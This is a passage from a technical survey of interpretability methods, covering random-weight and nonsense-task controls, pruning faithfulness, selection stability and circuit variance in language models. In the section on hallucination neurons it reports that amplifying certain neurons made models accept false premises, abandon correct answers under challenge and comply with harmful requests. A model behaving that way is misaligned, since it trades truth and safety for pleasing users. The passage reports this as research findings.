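The control should repeat the search as well as the final test. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) do this in *The Signs Were Always There*, which studies the vectors that a transformer's layers add to. They search for vector entries whose sign, positive or negative, separates words for a concept such as "animals" from the rest of the vocabulary. An entry scores 0.5 if its sign carries no information about the concept and 1 if its sign separates the words perfectly.

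To estimate the score expected by chance, they repeated the search on 100 random lists of 50 tokens. The 95th percentile of the best entry's score was between 0.63 and 0.65, depending on the model, so comparing the best entry with 0.5 would have produced false positives on lists of unrelated words. For real concepts, the best entry averaged between 0.85 and 0.88.

### Other tasks and new prompts

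A set of neurons can beat every matched control even if the model needs it for all text, so researchers also test it on other tasks. Accuracy alone can make the set look more specific than it is. Suppose the intact model favours the right verb number by 1 logit and the right tense by 10. If ablation lowers both margins by 2, the model gets the number wrong but still gets the tense right, so the set looks specific to number even though both margins fell equally. Reporting the change in logits, or choosing a second task with similar margins, avoids this problem.

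Another control is to ablate the set that the same method selected for a different behaviour. This is stricter than ablating a random set because both sets come from the same kind of search. Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs of the entries for "animals" in Qwen 3.5-4B, which lowered the logits of animal words by 11.55 on average. Flipping the entries for another concept, excluding any that the two concepts shared, lowered them by only 0.34, and flipping an equally large random set lowered them by 0.65. In Gemma 3-4B, the corresponding drops were 20.32, 3.47 and 3.16, so flipping unrelated entries had some effect, but much less than flipping the animal entries.

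Held-out prompts guard against overfitting, but they need to separate the feature being tested from others that correlate with it in the training prompts. For example, new sentences from the same template may still not separate grammatical number from a final "s". Sentences about "the children" would, because "children" is plural but doesn't end in "s".

### Masks that turn random networks into working ones

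An attribution ranking estimates effects in the intact model, whereas a learned mask changes the model until its output is right. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) showed how much a mask alone can change an image classifier's output. They took small networks with random weights and trained only a mask that kept or zeroed each weight, leaving the weights themselves untrained.

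An untrained network identifies about 10% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test with ten classes. Zhou and colleagues raised this to 95.3% with a learned mask, an effect they describe as "masking is training". A network with trained weights identified 97.7%. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the best masks of this kind reached 65.4%, while training the weights of the same network gave 75.4%. When they gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude and rescaled them according to how many the mask kept, accuracy on MNIST rose to 98.0%, slightly better than ordinary training.

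Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They gave each weight a trainable score, kept the top 30% in every layer, and updated the scores with a straight-through estimator. A masked random network with 20.6 million weights left classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as an ordinary trained network with 21.8 million. Training all the weights of the full network instead gave 78.1%.

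They explain this by arguing that a large network contains so many subnetworks that some are likely to perform well by chance. If each one has a tiny probability *q* of performing well and there are *S* of them, the probability that none does is about (1 − *q*)*ˢ*. With only 40 weights to keep or drop, there are about 1.1 trillion subnetworks. If one in a billion worked, about 1,100 of them would. The formula is an intuition rather than a proof, because the subnetworks are not independent as it assumes. They also found that masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, which fits this explanation because the number of possible masks is largest at 50%.

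The same thing happens with language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, generated one layer of random weights and reused it throughout a transformer, with a different learned mask each time. On German-to-English translation, the masked random model had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 29.45, compared with 34.66 for a trained model. A wider version, which also had trained word embeddings, reached 34.14. The fully random model did less well on a larger English-to-German dataset, scoring 17.29 against the trained model's 27.51.

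All these masks select individual weights and keep a large share of them, so the search has far more freedom than a search for a small set of neurons. Choosing 30% of about 69 million weights is equivalent to making roughly 60 million yes-or-no decisions, while choosing 18 of Pythia-1b's 131,072 neurons is equivalent to making about 254. The neuron search could fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels on at most about 254 prompts, so a neuron mask is much less able to create a behaviour from nothing. But 254 decisions may be plenty for a template with ten names and two answers, so how much a neuron mask can create needs to be measured in each case.

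### Comparing trained and untrained networks

The most direct check is to train the same mask on a model with random weights. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this with BERT in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They trained hard concrete masks and a classifier on top of the masked model. Each mask value covered one line of 768 weights in a matrix, which they call a neuron. They ran this training on the pretrained model, a version with trained word embeddings but random weights in every layer, and a version with everything random.

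| Task | Pretrained | Random layers, trained embeddings | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The score of 93.4 for parts of speech is weak evidence that BERT's layers contain a part-of-speech mechanism, because the score drops only 6 points when the layers are random. The embeddings already carry much of what the task needs, since most words have one usual part of speech. The drop is 33 points for grammatical dependencies, which is much better evidence that the trained layers matter. Cao and colleagues also found that the pretrained model's subnetworks were concentrated in particular layers, while those of the model with random layers were spread evenly.

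The classifier on top also learned, so not all of the accuracy on random models comes from the mask. When Cao and colleagues replaced the mask with a larger classifier, the classifier scored 53.3 on names in the fully random model, compared with 30.8 for the mask, but slightly lower than the mask on parts of speech. They conclude that masks are less prone than classifiers to learn a task on their own. The results on two of the three tasks reasonably support this conclusion, but the random-model control is still necessary.

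Other methods have this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. As a remedy, the paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates and testing them against explicit alternatives. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar finding.

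Nalagatla and colleagues got a better result with this control. In trained Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, an entry's sign separated the words of all 175 concepts well enough to reach their threshold of 0.75. With random weights, no concept reached it in either model. In Mistral 7B, 168 of 171 concepts reached it with trained weights and 11 of 175 with random ones. The researchers also saw a diamond-shaped lattice when they plotted all the entries across the layers, but random networks produced it too, so it was not evidence of learned structure.

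They attribute the 11 exceptions to similarities between word embeddings, which are stronger in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary may also leave fewer single-token words for each concept, and the tokens in a short list are more likely to agree by chance. If signs are random, ten tokens have a 1 in 512 chance of all agreeing on a given entry, so in a model with 4,096 entries they would all agree on about eight. This alone gives a score of about 0.75. A random-weight control should therefore use lists of the same length as the real experiment and have its own chance baseline. Repeating it with several random initialisations would also help, since each of these comparisons used only one.

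An untrained network can be too weak a control because it lacks the thousands of useful features that a trained model has. A mask might recombine those features into a behaviour that the trained model never had. Only fitting a mask to a nonsense task in the trained model can test for that.

### How Gao and colleagues prune a sparse model

The best test of this kind concerns the masks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which should make circuits smaller and easier to read. They tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote.

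Their units, called nodes, include MLP neurons, the channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the main vector. To find the circuit for a task, they follow these steps:

1. Give each node a trainable number between −1 and 1. Keep the node if the number is positive, and otherwise fix its activation at its average over the training data. The same choice applies to every prompt and token.
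2. Minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. For the backward pass, replace the yes-or-no choice with a sigmoid.
3. After training, adjust the number of nodes to find the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
4. Rescale and shift the circuit's output logits to improve the fit.

They also tuned the settings of this procedure separately for each model and task, in 32 rounds of eight pruning runs. A fair control would therefore have to allow the same 256 attempts at finding a small circuit for a nonsense target.

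At the same task loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models of similar ability. Learned masks also found much smaller circuits than attribution did. Ablating a circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, which is hard to explain if the mask created the behaviour. A circuit for a nonsense task could not pass this test, because the full model cannot perform that task even before ablation.

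One of the circuits that Gao and colleagues analysed by hand determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close the list with too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake. This is stronger evidence than a low loss on the original task because the prediction came from the circuit and concerned inputs unlike those used to find it.

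### Drori's nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced most of these results in two-layer models trained on simple stories, then tested whether the circuits reflected what the models were doing. One task used ten common names and required continuing "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". For the control, Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern no model would have learned from ordinary stories.

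Pruning still found a circuit for the nonsense task. About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the nonsense answer. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but without the control, a circuit of 30 nodes would look impressively small.

The nonsense task still sorts the names by gender, which the model represents, so the mask only had to connect a real distinction to the wrong words. A stricter control would divide the ten names into two arbitrary groups of five and repeat the search for several such divisions. If that also took about 30 nodes, the search could create the distinction as well as the connection. If it took hundreds, the small size of the nonsense circuit would partly reflect how easily the model's gender information can be redirected.

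Drori also compared individual nodes before and after pruning. The circuit for the real pronoun task used a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned model it attends equally to every token, because pruning removed all the nodes that compute its attention. The circuit still works because the remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over all the tokens still picks up the name. Drori argues that the full model could not have worked this way, and that the circuit therefore lacks a crucial part of the original computation.

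Pruning changed what some nodes responded to. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model and suppressed the question mark accordingly, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Someone who looked only at the pruned model would have labelled it a question detector. Researchers can easily check for such changes in any study with a learned mask by recording each selected neuron's activations with and without the mask and comparing what it responds to.

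### A hundred pruning runs

Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the sentences used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. Two rules therefore give the same answers:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender sentences and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must have mostly used the first rule or something like it.

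Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. Other runs with the same settings generalised correctly, so a researcher who ran the pruning once could have reached either conclusion by chance.

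The pruning data gave no reason to prefer the first rule, but the purpose was to find the rule the model uses, and anyone could have checked the model's behaviour on same-gender sentences. Testing on held-out sentences with opposite genders would not have revealed the failure, and neither would training the mask to match the full model's outputs instead of the right answers, because both rules match the model on those sentences. The pruning data, or at least the test data, has to include cases where plausible rules disagree.

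### How normalisation can help a circuit cheat

Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its size. Drori found that pruning makes the vector before the final normalisation smaller, so dividing by its size enlarges what remains. Suppose the full model's vector has size 50, with a component of 5 in the direction of the right answer. Normalisation reduces that component to 0.1. Now suppose a circuit keeps only a tenth of the component, 0.5, but its whole vector has size 1. Normalisation leaves the component at 0.5, so the circuit favours the right answer five times as strongly as the full model does.

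To prevent this, one can record the divisors from the full model on each prompt and use them in the pruned model. In the example, 0.5 divided by 50 is 0.01, so the circuit would need many more nodes to reach the same loss. Freezing the divisors in this way led to much larger circuits in Drori's experiments.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In a model with vectors of 3,072 entries, the circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences, but in one with 1,024 entries they generalised worse. Drori suggests that the result may depend on the tuned settings. Each set of 100 runs shared the settings that had worked best in an earlier search, so the runs were not fully independent. Freezing still seems right in principle, because it removes one way for a small circuit to score well without containing most of the computation.

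### Replies and better ablations

Drori also measured how much the loss rose when each node was ablated from the full model, and checked how many of the 20 most important nodes were in the circuits. All the circuits did poorly. Drori is not convinced that this discredits them, because the missing nodes were often active on almost everything and had no clear meaning. These nodes may only keep the activations in their normal range, much as a constant term would. But they must vary somewhat, because Drori saw the same pattern with mean ablation, which would not affect a constant node.

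The main reason for caution about applying these results to Gao and colleagues is that they replaced removed nodes with averages, whereas Drori used zeros because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 extra nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in their own experiments. The fairest test would be to run the nonsense task on Gao and colleagues' models with their procedure, but nobody appears to have done this.

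Another reply to Drori's post attributes the problem to cancellation. In a large network, a search can find important nodes whose effects cancel when they are ablated together. Suppose the kept nodes contribute 2 to *f*, and two others, P and Q, contribute 3 and −3, so the full model has *f* = 2. Ablating both P and Q leaves *f* at 2, so the circuit looks perfect without them. Ablating only P gives −1, which changes the answer, and ablating only Q gives 5.

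The commenter proposes ablating subsets of what lies outside the circuit, rather than all of it at once. The subsets can be random, or a second optimisation can choose the one that raises the loss most. In the example, it would choose P alone and expose the problem. If the second optimisation could choose freely on every prompt, it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise, so the commenter's group makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. They also think this removes the need to freeze layer normalisation.

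This method would not find every missing neuron. In the invented model where either A or B is enough for "are", a circuit that keeps only A still outputs "are" after a plural subject, whether or not B is ablated to zero. The method tests whether the excluded neurons can disrupt the circuit, but finding backups such as B still requires ablating the circuit itself.

A third commenter responded to the vision results with random weights, which Drori cites as a reason for suspicion. The commenter argued that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but the shape of a real screw can still reveal something about its purpose. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the nonsense task. Such controls show that a circuit with a low loss could have come from the search, but not that any particular circuit did. The attention patterns and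 the changed nodes are more direct evidence because they come from comparing a circuit with the original model.

As Drori notes, none of this refutes weight-sparse training. The fault is in the pruning, and sparse models might still be easier to understand with a better method. But the evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits relies on the same pruning, so researchers would need to remeasure that advantage with a more faithful method. Drori expects attribution-based circuits to be more faithful than pruned ones, because the attribution-based search does not optimise the circuits' loss directly, but nobody had yet checked this.

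## Testing whether the selection is stable and unique

A set of neurons can pass an intervention test and beat every control, yet be only one of many sets that would do so. In Drori's 100 pruning runs, for example, the same settings produced circuits that followed different rules. A researcher who wants to refer to "the neurons for X" therefore has to repeat the search and find out why the results differ.

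### Which repeats to run

Each repeat should change one thing, because different changes point to different causes.

| What to change | How | Why the selection might change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Resample them, or write new ones from the same templates | There are too few prompts, or many neurons are close to the cut-off |
| Random seed | Use a new starting mask and data order on the same prompts | Several sets reach about the same loss |
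| Wording | Put the same task in a different template | The model processes the templates differently |
| Comparison input | Use another comparison prompt or kind of ablation | The new comparison tests a different part of the computation |
| Settings | Vary the sparsity penalty, cut-off or scoring method | The set reflects the procedure as well as the model |

The easiest way to vary the prompts is the bootstrap. The researcher draws *n* prompts at random, with replacement, from the original *n*, so each resample contains about 63% of the originals, some more than once. The researcher then reruns the whole search on each resample.

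Researchers should report how often each neuron appears across the runs, as De Cao and colleagues did for their 25 runs, because very different patterns of selection can give the same average Jaccard index. Suppose ten neurons appear in every run and 20 others each appear in a random half of the runs. Two runs then select about 20 neurons each and share about 15, for an index of 0.6. The index would also be about 0.6 if no neurons were stable and about 27 each appeared in a random three quarters of the runs.

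Testing the set from each run on the other run's prompts can show whether the differences between the sets matter. If both sets do equally well on both groups of prompts, the neurons that differ make no measurable difference to the behaviour. If each set does better on its own kind of prompt, by more than the difference between repeated runs on one kind of prompt, the model may process the two kinds differently.

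### Why a sparsity penalty may keep either of two neurons

Some studies select neurons with a sparse classifier instead of a mask. The classifier predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations, and an L1 penalty on the weights' absolute values drives most weights to exactly zero.

Suppose the activations of neurons U and V have a correlation of 0.95. The label has a correlation of 0.50 with U and 0.48 with V. With everything scaled to the same variance, training minimises

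½ × (average squared error) + λ(|*w*_U| + |*w*_V|)

With λ = 0.3, U gets a weight of 0.2 and V gets zero. With U included, V's correlation with the remaining error is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.29. This is below λ, so adding V would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. If the two neurons' correlations with the label were swapped in a new sample, the classifier would keep V and drop U. An L2 penalty of the same strength, applied to half the sum of the squared weights, would keep both neurons, with weights of 0.25 for U and 0.19 for V.

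With 100 examples, evenly split between the two labels, sampling error would make V look better than U about 26% of the time. With 500 examples, this falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it almost never happens. The selection is then stable, but V still predicts the label almost as well as U, so a stable selection need not be unique.

Learned masks have a similar problem. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to an output of 4, and each contribution is multiplied by a mask value between 0 and 1. The task loss is (4 − *f*)², where *f* is the masked output, and the penalty is 5 times the sum of the mask values. The total loss then depends only on that sum, and it is lowest when the sum is 1.375. Values of 1 and 0.375 round to keeping one neuron, while two values of about 0.69 round to keeping both. These solutions have the same loss before rounding, so which neurons are kept depends on the starting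 values.

The classifier uses only activations, so two neurons can substitute for each other in it if they are active on the same prompts, even if they have quite different effects on the output. For a mask, the neurons' effects on the output have to be interchangeable. A neuron that correlates closely with a selected one is therefore only a candidate substitute until someone intervenes on it.

### The original claim about hallucination neurons

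A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate. They sampled ten answers to each of many questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to the MLP's output by the length of the whole output, and averaged this ratio over the answer's tokens.

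They then trained a classifier with an L1 penalty to distinguish the tokens of false answers from those of true answers and from all other tokens. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". Gemma-3-4B has about 35 of them. A classifier that used them detected false answers to trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for one that used the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%. The results were similar in the other five models, except that the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random ones on questions about things that don't exist.

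Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons causally control "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. But they describe no random-neuron control for these interventions, so tripling the activations of other, equally active neurons might have had the same effect.

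### The audit

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They used TriviaQA, the biomedical questions of BioASQ and the web searches of NQ-Open. Unlike the original method, theirs fixed the strength of the penalty and kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including those more active on correct answers. It selected far fewer neurons than the original.

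The neurons predicted hallucinations but did less well in the checks for uniqueness. In Gemma, the probability that the classifier scored a random false answer above a random correct one was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Guessing would give 0.5 on each.

| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to one outside the set | 7 | 8 | 4 |
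| Average Jaccard index across five bootstrap fits | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the set also at the top of an L2 ranking | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate that the classifier left out. Cavus and colleagues infer that the L1 penalty picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons. That is plausible, but they don't report how often randomly chosen neurons have such a correlate. A correlation of 0.7 also means two neurons share only about half of their variance, so some of these correlates may be poor substitutes.

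The other two checks are strict for small sets. Cavus and colleagues treat an average Jaccard index below 0.7 as a warning, but two sets of four neurons that differ by one neuron have an index of only 0.6. The L2 comparison considers only as many top neurons as the sparse classifier selected, so for TriviaQA, a neuron ranked 11th out of 348,160 would count as missing. The averages are also imprecise because they come from only five resamples.

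Moving classifiers between datasets gives more direct evidence against uniqueness. The sets selected on NQ-Open and BioASQ had no neurons in common, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ. Different neurons evidently carry much of the same information. No neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's sets, but one in layer 16 appeared in the sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ, and also in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating that neuron alone but have not done so.

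### The causal evidence in the audit

Cavus and colleagues also tested the selected neurons by suppressing them (setting their activations to zero) and by doubling their activations. They compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of 500 questions the model answered correctly, averaged over five seeds.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons | Selected neurons doubled |
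|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

The numbers don't strongly support their conclusion that the neurons have a causal effect that random neurons do not reproduce. In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, more than half as much. The difference is one percentage point, or five questions in 500. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 comes from comparing the suppressed model with the unmodified one, so it doesn't test whether the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

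In MedGemma, intervening on the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the drop from intervening on the selected neurons. Random interventions can therefore raise or lower accuracy by about as much as interventions on the selected neurons.

The direction of the effect is also odd. If these neurons cause false answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. The model may have refused to answer more often, and the scoring counted refusals as errors. Alternatively, the sets may have included neurons that are more active on correct answers. The audit did not repeat the original tests of compliance, so the main causal claim of Gao and colleagues still lacks a random-neuron control.

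Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran a similar search in five models and six domains. Across five seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.467, which they take to confirm that the signal is genuine. Cavus and colleagues treat almost the same figure as a warning. This overlap is far greater than chance would give, but it also means that more than a third of a typical set changes from one seed to the next. That much variation is surprising for a classifier of this kind, because its loss has no separate local minima that different seeds could reach. Possible reasons are near-ties between correlated neurons, training that stopped too early, or seeds that also changed the training data.

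Their classifiers scored 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains, and they conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But the same neurons might be informative in a new domain and need different weights. Retraining the weights on a fixed set of neurons would test this. The drop could also arise because the domains included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong label is not a hallucination in the usual sense.

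### How much circuits vary between samples

The most thorough repeated tests used circuits made of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, so their results apply to neurons only by analogy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) first measured how much a connection's importance varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was about half its average. For a gradient estimate of the same effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

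Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but not enough to reliably order connections with similar scores. Suppose the true averages of two connections differ by 5% and their errors are independent. With 100 prompts, exact scores would put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and gradient scores with a standard deviation equal to their average would do so about 36% of the time. If the cut-off falls between the two connections, getting their order wrong produces a different circuit.

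Across all models and tasks, circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets, and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues infer that circuits are more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. This comparison is hard to interpret, because averages over bootstrap resamples should vary about as much as averages over new datasets of the same size. Something else probably differed between the conditions, such as the number of prompts. The paraphrasing test also left out subject-verb agreement.

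Changing the method had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared the circuits from seven combinations of scoring method, averaging and ablation with the most typical of the seven. For the task with two named people, one combination gave a circuit of nine connections that shared only one connection with the typical circuit, which had six. But all seven circuits for that task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it is not surprising that they disagree with each other.

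Méloux and colleagues suggest using at least 100 bootstrap resamples and requiring an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable, though they describe the threshold as tentative. They also note that instability alone does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since some of it may come from noise that better estimates could remove.

### A score with less noise

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of it does. They changed the form of integrated gradients that blends the inputs of the two prompts. The usual score multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Their score, called conductance, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then sums the products.

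Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path and then stays at 3, while the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The activation's rise adds 3 to the output. The usual score multiplies 3 by the average gradient, which gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, because the average includes the second half, when the activation wasn't changing. Conductance multiplies the change in each half by the gradient in that half, which gives 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3.

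Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each task and compared the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Part of the variation between samples therefore came from the scoring method.

Circuits still varied with the wording of the prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits for single prompts fell into two groups according to the template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it into another, where it promoted singular verbs. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.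 The patching result is better evidence of different circuits than the low overlap is, because circuits that overlap little can still be interchangeable.

### Seventy-five circuits that look different

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests directly for interchangeable circuits. The model's task is to copy a word, such as producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers grouped words by how common they are and searched for circuits on each of four groups and on a mixture. Three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections.

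The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency group had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, only slightly higher than the 0.366 for pairs from different groups. A researcher who extracted one circuit for common words and one for rare words could easily have reported two mechanisms.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports several tests that suggest otherwise. Within a frequency group, circuits from one sample were as accurate on another sample's prompts as on their own. Adding connections found in only one condition to those found in all five improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition those connections came from. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

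They also checked whether the same procedure could find a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also worked on each other's prompts, while the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing, although two mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

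The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were right on 92.1% of common-word prompts, but circuits from common words on only 71.7% of rare-word prompts. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. Circuits for subject-verb agreement also transferred well between frequency groups, but in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better than the rare-word ones.

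### A study that found functional differences

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Using GPT-2 small and the task with two named people, he varied seven choices that a competent analyst could defend, including the scoring method, the kind of ablation, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

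Mahale turned each circuit into a short description of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The most common description, which fit 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, which fit 28%, placed it in a few components in late layers. Two random combinations gave different descriptions 73% of the time.

Circuit size explains a large part of this. About a third of the circuits had ten connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a circuit of ten cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the descriptions differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. That is much lower than 73%, but still too high for a regulator to rely on a single circuit.

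To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked whether they were right on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, counting both right and both wrong as agreement. He then computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.015, so the circuits agreed almost exactly as often as two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would. Mahale takes this as an answer to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

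### How far the two results conflict

Both studies used connections rather than neurons, so the choice of unit explains little of the conflict. The range of circuits each study compared explains more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method fixed and compared circuits that mostly performed well. Mahale's smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, which is close to chance, so they have hardly any function to share.

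The choice of metric explains most of the remaining difference between the two studies. In all but the smallest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, and pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual examples. Two circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples, and kappa might well have been near zero there too. In Mahale's study, agreement also rose to 92% as accuracy reached 95%. The two studies thus found similar agreement among accurate circuits, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* emphasised how often the circuits were both right, while Mahale emphasised whether their errors coincided.

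The right test depends on the claim. Accuracy on new prompts tests whether each circuit is enough to perform the task. If two circuits are the same computation, their errors should coincide more than by chance, at least when both are tested with the same ablation. Mahale's kappa is therefore informative only if all the circuits were tested on the same prompts with the same ablation. In his study, the seed selects the prompts and the ablation also varies, but he does not describe a common test for all circuits. A difference in prompts or ablation could produce a kappa near zero even for identical circuits.

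The results also depend on what the researchers varied. In Mahale's study, fixing either the seed or the wording hardly changed how often the descriptions differed. The evaluation metric had by far the largest effect of the seven choices. These findings are compatible with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which varied only the words and the sample in its main experiment. The two tasks also differ, and copying a word may leave less room for different strategies than working out who received an object.

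### Noise, substitutes or several mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) offer a better way to decide whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms. They made several versions of four tasks, such as versions with active and passive sentences, and found a circuit for each version. They then tested each circuit on the other versions' prompts. They counted a circuit as failing on another version only if it performed worse than that version's own circuit by more than the noise estimated from bootstrap resamples.

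Of 136 pairs, 43 worked in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The pairs that worked in only one direction are ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other. The seven that worked in neither are good evidence of different mechanisms within one task. Overlap would have been a poor guide, because the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one and 0.45 for those that worked in neither.

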